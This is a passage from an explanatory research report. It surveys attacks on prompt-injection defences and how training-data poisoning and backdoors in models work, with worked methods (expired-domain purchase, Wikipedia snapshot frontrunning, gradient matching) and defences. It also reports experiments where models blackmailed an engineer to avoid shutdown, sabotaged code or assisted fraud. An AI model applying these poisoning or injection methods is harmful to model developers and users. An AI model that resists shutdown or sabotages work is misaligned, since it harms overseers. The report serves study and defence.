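| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
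| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

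The original claims were very different. MetaSecAlign's designers reported that 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it. Data Sentinel reportedly missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tried a fixed set of attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded.

Human attackers succeeded in every setting where the team tested them. The search attacker succeeded 69% of the time, and the humans 100%, on a subset of defences and tasks that both tried. The human figure combines the whole group's results, so it does not describe what one typical person could do.

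The rates don't show which defence is best, because the tests and attackers differed. They also don't show how much an attack would cost in practice, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. The researchers still consider filters useful against careless or unskilled attackers.

Researchers attribute the failure of the three defences based on training to the designers' use of training attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. In most of the successful attacks on these defences, the hostile text was made to look as if it came from a higher-ranked source. Experience with images suggests that developers need to optimise new attacks during training, and even then can expect protection only against the kinds of attack they used. Developers of deployed agents have moved in that direction by repeatedly attacking and retraining their models.

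### Google: the same model at 18% and 94.6%

Google's results with Gemini show how much the choice of test matters. Shi and colleagues first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. They then ran three automated attackers against Gemini 2.5 itself to try to steal a passport number. The training had included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

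| Attacker | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (writes natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (writes natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (combines random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points. Protection against strings of random tokens carried over completely to the calendar, but protection against TAP, which needed only 2,160 queries, hardly carried over. The comparison also isn't a controlled test of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model in general. Shi and colleagues think this probably made it more susceptible to attacks in natural language.

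In the calendar test, a simple warning protected better than the training did. When Google followed the untrusted text with an instruction not to reveal private information, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 only 10.8% of the time. Using the warning with Gemini 2.5 lowered that to 6.2%. The warning can get in the way when a user wants to share private information. It may also protect less well against a stronger attacker, since Nasr and colleagues easily got around other prompt-based defences.

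### OpenAI: a trained attacker for the browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack this agent:

1. The attacker writes a hostile text and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the agent on that text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
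3. The attacker uses the record to revise its text, and repeats this several times before choosing a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the final version works.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the attacks that succeeded, and adjusts its other safeguards.

In one simulated case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used this attack to improve the defences and released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users.

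OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, so it may find weaknesses before they do. But OpenAI's account of the method gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how much the update helped. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Later OpenAI models have made uneven progress. GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate for attacks made directly through chat and a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

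### Anthropic: newer models and newer attacks

In an August 2025 pilot of Anthropic's browser agent, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% with them. The software developer Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

In November 2025, Anthropic said it was also using reinforcement learning to train its models on simulated web pages containing hostile instructions. It rewarded a model for recognising those instructions and refusing to follow them. In a test with 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Improved safeguards, including classifiers that scan web content, lowered this to 1.4%.

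Anthropic has since kept a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside specialists and monitoring of real use. It trains future models and safeguards on the attacks that succeed. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Anthropic replaced its original browser test with one containing stronger attacks, because no attack in the original worked against its newest models.

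On the new test, Opus 4.5 did much worse than in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against the model alone and 16.7% with the best safeguards from November. Those safeguards had blocked more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the earlier test, but only about one in twenty in the new one. The settings and grading also changed, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that protection can become outdated within a year.

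The models themselves have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests run before the model's release, compares it with Opus 4.8 on two measures. The browser comparison in the first row comes from the new Chrome test. The models had no additional safeguards in any of these results.

| Test | Older model | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New browser test | 17.6% (Opus 4.5) | 3.8% |
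| Gray Swan test: success within 15 attempts | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) | 2.0% |
| Coding: share of attempts that succeeded | 7.03% (Opus 4.8) | 0.56% |
| Coding: tasks broken within 200 attempts each | 23 of 40 (Opus 4.8) | 13 of 40 |

The second test used 1,130 attacks from a public competition, supplied by the security company Gray Swan. The success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on this test.

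The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 0% attack success rate against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. With Anthropic's newer safeguards, no attacks in the Chrome test succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

A low success rate per attempt can still leave many tasks open to attack. In the coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 tasks, or 8,000 in total, so 0.56% is about 45 successes. These were spread over 13 tasks, so a persistent attacker could break nearly a third of the 40. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate against the earlier Opus 4.5 in a different test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

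Robustness also depends on the task. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

### Do these tests answer the criticism?

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues and agrees that fixed sets of attacks can give false confidence. It argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact test tasks and make many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection.

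In the coding test, however, the attacker developed its attacks on earlier models, and Anthropic then ran them against Opus 5. Gemini 2.5 looked strong against attacks prepared for its predecessor but much weaker once attackers worked on it directly. The coding results therefore show a clear improvement over Opus 4.8, but they don't show how Opus 5 would do against an attacker trained on it. Anthropic had previously paid outsiders to find attacks on its latest models, but was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card.

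Attackers can also exploit repeated retraining. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can poison a system that retrains safeguards on newly discovered attacks.

Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably make up for weak adversarial training. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) used PGD to attack the images given to models that process both images and text. They added an instruction to ignore any text in the image and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from success. After 300 steps, the loss for a model with extensive adversarial training was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. The attack succeeded against a model without such training, even with the instruction. In another model, longer reasoning helped little until the researchers adversarially trained the part that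 processes images.

For text, reasoning before acting had a mixed effect in Anthropic's coding test. It lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%, but the rate for Opus 5 was slightly higher with reasoning (0.56%) than without it (0.41%).

### Training on the test, or on the reasons

Retraining on known failures can also produce a model that passes a test without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this in tests without an outside attacker. The tests put Claude in invented situations where it could pursue a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved:

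| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

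Showing the model good behaviour in situations very like the test had surprisingly little effect. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. Examples in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though they are less like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues then used separate automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on situations like the test had not reduced misbehaviour in these audits, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had also trained an earlier product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such situations. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training.

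The quality of the responses seems to matter as well as their subject. In the last step of producing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%. The experiments do not fully explain why the rewritten responses worked better.

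Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI also lowered the blackmail rate on the test, from 65% to 19%. *Teaching Claude Why* does not test whether any of this training would protect a model from someone searching for a hostile prompt.

Related research suggests that background material affects what a model learns from examples. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models received identical training on good behaviour but adopted different values because they had first learned from documents describing different principles. But new failures continue to appear. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments.

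Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement would survive later training. They gave several versions of a smaller Claude model further reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage. But this later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain after fine-tuning for an unrelated task, or after someone tried to train the good behaviour away.

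## How do attackers get tampered data or weights into training, and how much do they need?

Attackers can get tampered data into training by publishing it where developers collect data, sometimes for less than $100. In experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, but such backdoors do not always survive the developer's later training. Researchers have also found documents from one real poisoning campaign in a public web archive, but they have not measured the campaign's effect on any model.

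### Adding text before a crawler collects it

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples, such as good answers to questions. Programs called crawlers download the web pages automatically, and many of the collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of these pages.

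The most direct route into pretraining is to put text on a page before a crawler visits. Attackers can do this on their own websites, or in the comment sections of other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment would reach the final training collection:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
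- 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages survived the conversion to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the collection, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have comments. Automated commenting software could handle that many. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and some sites may block such software, so the true chance may be lower. They also found that online advertisements would not work, because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load.

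### Buying expired domains

Many image collections are too large to distribute as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems. Their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and developers download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this:

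1. The maintainer lists an image on somebody's website.
2. The owner stops paying for the domain name, and it expires.
3. The attacker buys the domain and puts a different image at the same address.
4. Developers who download the collection after that get the new image with the old caption.

They called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer receive different content from the same address. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought more:

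| Collection | Number of images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.1 million | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |

The attacker can't change the captions but can choose which captioned images to replace. To make a model call a certain photograph an apple, the attacker could buy domains that host images captioned "apple" and serve poisoned images there. Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. When they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, the trained model gave the target photograph the chosen wrong label in 60% of cases.

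They also bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests for images. In six months they counted more than 800 collection downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two collections for signs of existing poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement.

The maintainers of six of the collections have since closed this route by publishing a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The most popular download program can check these hashes. But three collections that appeared after the first version of the study had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues updated it.

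### Timing an edit to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time probably won't reach a training dataset. But developers use snapshots of the site, and if an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the false text stays in that snapshot even after an editor corrects the article. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning. At the time of their study, Wikipedia was publishing snapshots twice a month.

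The program copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict when it would reach article i:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, and the times marked "prev" come from the previous one. For example, if the previous snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 09:10, a new one starting at 02:00 should reach it at about 11:10. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the actual time. The attacker has to edit the article before the snapshot reaches it, but editing too early gives editors time to undo the change. About 32% of the corrections took editors more than an hour.

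From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these estimates. Before publishing, they told Wikipedia's operators about the weakness and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until editors had checked it.

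Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent pretraining collection, according to Graf and colleagues. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect about 0.004% of the collection. That small share would still be hundreds of thousands of documents, because English Wikipedia has millions of articles.

### Corrupting labels or feedback, and publishing tampered weights

Attackers can also target later stages of training. Developers often pay outside contractors to label examples or write answers, and an attacker could become one of these contractors. Developers also train models on preference pairs, which contain a prompt, a better response and a worse one. An attacker who supplies these pairs can mark the harmful response as the better one whenever the prompt contains a trigger.

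In one experiment, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. The attack succeeded 30% of the time against Pythia-2.8B and 7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, although both models had learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned pairs. The paper suggests that training a model to rank one response above another does not necessarily make it write the preferred response.

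Instead of poisoning training data, an attacker can publish a tampered model for others to download. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) includes a method that writes a backdoor directly into the weights. An attacker can also tamper with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what a larger model does. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes malicious adapters that keep their backdoors after a user merges them with harmless ones. The amount of poisoned data hardly matters in these attacks, because the attacker controls the training and needs only one developer to download the result.

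### Visible triggers and correctly labelled poisons

The poisoned photographs in Gu and colleagues' *BadNets* have a visible trigger, a yellow square, and a false label, "speed limit". Nothing in the clean data contradicts the link between the two, but anyone who looks at the photographs will notice that the labels are wrong.

A more careful attacker leaves the labels correct and makes small changes to the pixels instead. Suppose the attacker wants the finished classifier to call one particular photograph of a stop sign, x*, a "speed limit" sign. The attacker controls a few training photographs of real speed-limit signs and may change each pixel by at most ε. Finding the best changes is a problem with two levels:

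min over Δ of L(F_Θ(Δ)(x*), z_adv)

subject to Θ(Δ) = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ + Δᵢ), zᵢ)

- Δᵢ is the change to training photograph xᵢ. It is zero for photographs that the attacker does not control.
- zᵢ is the correct label of xᵢ, and z_adv is the wrong label that the attacker wants for x*.
- The second line is the developer's problem, which is ordinary training on the altered photographs. It produces the weights Θ(Δ).
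- The first line is the attacker's problem, which is to choose the changes so that the classifier trained on them gets x* wrong.

The attacker never alters x*, and the classifier needs no trigger. To plant a backdoor instead, the attacker replaces x* in the first line with photographs that contain a trigger.

Solving this exactly is impractical, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier to test each choice of Δ. If one training run took an hour, testing 1,000 choices would take six weeks.

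### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, avoided the repeated training by comparing gradients. The attacker wants a training step that lowers the loss on the poisons also to lower the loss for calling x* a speed-limit sign. The two gradients are

g* = ∇_Θ L(F_Θ(x*), z_adv)

g(Δ) = Σ over the poisons of ∇_Θ L(F_Θ(xᵢ + Δᵢ), zᵢ)

and the attacker minimises

B(Δ) = 1 − (g* · g(Δ)) / (‖g*‖ ‖g(Δ)‖)

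B is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The attack goes as follows:

1. Train a substitute classifier on clean photographs and hold its weights fixed.
2. Compute g*, the gradient that would teach it the wrong answer for x*.
3. Compute the gradient of the correctly labelled poisons.
4. Adjust the poisons' pixels within ε to lower B, and repeat from step 3.
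5. Publish the poisons with their correct labels.

Suppose a classifier has only two weights and g* = (3, 4). If the unaltered photographs give a gradient of (4, −3), which is at right angles to g*, then B = 1 and training on them does not help the attacker. If the attacker changes the pixels until the gradient is (4, 3), then B = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A training step that subtracts 0.01 times this gradient from the weights lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24.

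This is an approximation, because the attacker matches the gradients at only one of the many sets of weights the developer's classifier passes through during training. But Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons worked on new networks trained from scratch. Defenders can use the same method to generate simulated poisons for training.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount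 of text, bringing the total to 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that the models would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the models had learned to follow instructions.

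| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, although the largest model had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, increased by 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increases exceeded 200.

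They found a similar pattern when they resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The formula they fitted to those results is

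attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 for an 80% success rate, and about 34 out of 100,000. The share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the count barely changes. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the results equally well.

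The researchers did not test models larger than 13 billion weights or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They also put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether an attacker could get such documents past a developer's filters.

### Whether pretraining poisons survive later training

Souly and colleagues tested persistence on a small scale. They took the model that switched to German and fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. The test was easy for the defender because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot write such examples.

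*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived later training, but most backdoors that made it obey harmful requests did not.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned data could teach a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's program when the model encounters a trigger. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that type commands into a computer. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could occur in the victim's own work.

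The most effective poisons were ordinary documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. They worked better than sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Anthropic's training on documents about its constitution works in a similar way, but for a good purpose. After three stages of clean training, the share of prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts was:

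| Model size (weights) | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, and the last two stages of clean training hardly reduced it.

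In contrast, Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from a larger model. Their poisons had no trigger and favoured one brand over another, for example Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, pretrained models of all sizes chose the favoured brand about 19 percentage points more often than clean models did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was 7.4 points for a model with 65 million weights and 2.6 points for one with 1.3 billion.

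The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Clean fine-tuning may easily change how a model compares two brands, because it changes how the model answers questions in general, but it doesn't train the model on a trigger that never occurs in the clean data. Hu and colleagues' largest model was also three times the size of Graf and colleagues', and all of these models are small by current standards. Neither a developer nor an attacker can therefore be sure whether a poison will survive ordinary later training.

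### Does the count or the share matter?

Graf and colleagues' results also provide a check on the count. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so a larger model with a smaller share of poison can receive as much poison as a smaller model with a larger share. The table compares two such pairs of models, with the poison tokens calculated from the model sizes and shares.

| Model size (weights) | Share of poison | Poison tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
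|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

After pretraining, models with about the same amount of poison shifted by about the same amount, although the poison's share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' findings, even though these poisons had no trigger. After fine-tuning, the larger model kept much less of the shift, so the amount of poison is a better predictor of whether a model learns the poison than of whether it keeps it. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their results can't separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the share.

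The number of poisoned examples probably matters most when the clean data contain little about what the attacker wants the model to learn. A model learns nothing about a trigger from a million more ordinary documents if none of them contains it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution from extra clean data.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. One factor is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate they tried and 20 at the highest. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step also made each one less effective.

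The share matters when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted text and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. The relative rise Δ approximately followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε here is the share of poisoned data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, an attacker with a tenth of the share would do a tenth of the damage. An attacker with a fixed number of documents would therefore do less and less damage as training collections grew. The share also mattered in tests of a poisoning method called Phantom Transfer.

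### Poison Fountain and other real events

In January 2026, news outlets reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage AI models by corrupting their training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the campaign asks website owners to pass its poisoned data to AI companies' crawlers. On the campaign's website, its organizers describe machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. An unnamed source told *The Register* that the organizers work for major American AI companies.

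In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the campaign's output towards training collections. They downloaded 2,000 of its documents in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of those checked, 68% contained invented facts, faulty logic or misused programming functions.

They then ran the documents through public filtering programs like those developers use to prepare training data. The code passed one such program 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code from the software-sharing site GitHub. This result assumes that someone has uploaded the poisoned code to a public site, because that program does not process web pages. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text passed, depending on the program. The filters rejected text mainly because of its format, not because it was wrong.

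Few of the documents seem to have spread widely. In the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own site. They also checked one website run by someone else that was serving the poison, and the archives had no record of it. AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what those collect, so they may have collected more of the documents or filtered them out.

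Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the documents, so the campaign's effect on models is unknown. The 250-document result is a poor guide to that effect because Souly and colleagues' documents all paired the same trigger with the same response, while Poison Fountain's contain many unrelated errors. The campaign is therefore closer to Halder and colleagues' general corruption, where the corrupted share of the training data matters, and 14 documents are a negligible share of any web-scale collection.

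Nepenthes, another kind of anti-AI tool, traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used published training collection, and found one page from the maze.

False text can also affect an AI product without entering its training. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributed this partly to members of a Reddit community who post false stories for AI systems to pick up. An AI search tool reads web pages when a user asks a question, so it can repeat a new falsehood that its underlying model never trained on.

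## Can training on simulated poisons protect a model from real ones?

Training on simulated poisons has protected small image classifiers against several kinds of real ones. In one test it cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 0%, but it lowered accuracy by about four percentage points and made training take sixteen times as long. Ordinary adversarial training also works against poisons that change every pixel slightly, but it can make a model easier to backdoor when the poisons carry a small visible sticker.

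### Making poisons during training

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, designed a form of adversarial training in which the training program generates poisons instead of adversarial examples. They started from the attacker's two-level problem, which is to alter training photographs so that the finished model gives a chosen photograph x* the wrong label z_adv. Let X be the training photographs, p the attacker's changes to them and d the defender's changes. The defender's objective is then

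max over d of E [ min over p of L(F_Θ(X + p + d)(x*), z_adv) ]

- Θ(X + p + d) stands for the weights that result from training on the altered photographs.
- "min over p" is the attacker's part, which is to make the wrong label as easy as possible for the model to give.
- "max over d" is the defender's part, which is to make the wrong label as hard as possible to give.
- E is the average over the photographs and wrong labels that an attacker might choose, because the defender doesn't know which ones a real attacker has in mind.

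Training uses only the sum X + p + d, where X is the original data, p is the attacker's change and d is the defender's. A defender who knew p could set d = −p and undo the attack. Without knowing p, the defender can still run any known poisoning method on stand-in targets from the training data, then train the model to classify those targets correctly despite the poison.

Each training step goes as follows:

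1. Draw a batch of photographs and split it at random into would-be poisons and would-be targets. Each photograph becomes a would-be poison with probability s.
2. Give the targets a false label, namely the most common label among the would-be poisons. With a different random label for each target, the gradients would largely cancel out.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run five steps of a poisoning attack, such as gradient matching, on the would-be poisons.
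4. Put the two groups back together, restore the true labels, and train on the whole batch.

An attacker typically needs about 250 steps on a substitute model. Five can be enough for the defender, partly because the training program attacks the exact model it is training.

### One batch by hand

Suppose a batch contains eight photographs of road signs and s is 0.75. Six photographs, four of speed-limit signs and two of stop signs, become would-be poisons. The other two, both of stop signs, become the targets, with the false label "speed limit".

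Suppose also that the gradients are the same as in the earlier two-weight example of gradient matching. The gradient for teaching the model the false label is (3, 4), and the gradient for the poisons after the five attack steps is (4, 3). A training step of size 0.01 on the six poisons alone would lower the loss for the false label by about 0.24.

But the program also trains on the two targets with their true label, "stop". If the model is undecided between the two labels, the gradient for "stop" is the opposite of the gradient for "speed limit", or (−3, −4). The total gradient is then (4, 3) + (−3, −4) = (1, −1), and the same step raises the loss for the false label by about 0.01. In practice the two gradients rarely balance so closely, but training on the targets with their true label always counteracts the poisons.

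### Results by type of attack

Geiping and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with s = 0.75. In most attacks, the poisons differed from the original photographs by no more than 16 brightness levels per pixel. The fourth column shows results for a model trained on the same attack it was later tested against, and the last column shows results for a model trained on gradient matching.

| Attack | What the developer retrains | No defence | Trained on the same attack | Trained on gradient matching |
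|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole model | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison (simulates a few training steps) | Whole model | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope (imitates the target's activations) | All layers of a pretrained model | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs (imitates the target's activations) | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
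| Hidden trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training on gradient-matching poisons also protected against the other attacks, sometimes better than training on those attacks did. All of these attacks make small changes across the whole image, so the result shows protection against new methods of finding such changes, but not against new kinds of change. The success rates are also rough, since most come from 20 trials. An attack that fails 20 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%.

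Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.0% to 88.3% in the first row. In the MetaPoison test it fell from 86.1% to 81.3%, or to 78.4% with training on gradient matching. Training the whole model took 4 hours and 14 minutes with the defence and 16 minutes without it.

To see why the defence worked, Geiping and colleagues plotted the activations of poisons and targets. In an undefended model, the poisons clustered around the target and caused the model to assign it to their class. In a defended model they no longer did so, and if a poison did come close to the target, the model assigned it to the target's class despite its training label, in effect treating it as a mislabelled photograph.

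### Attackers who know about the defence

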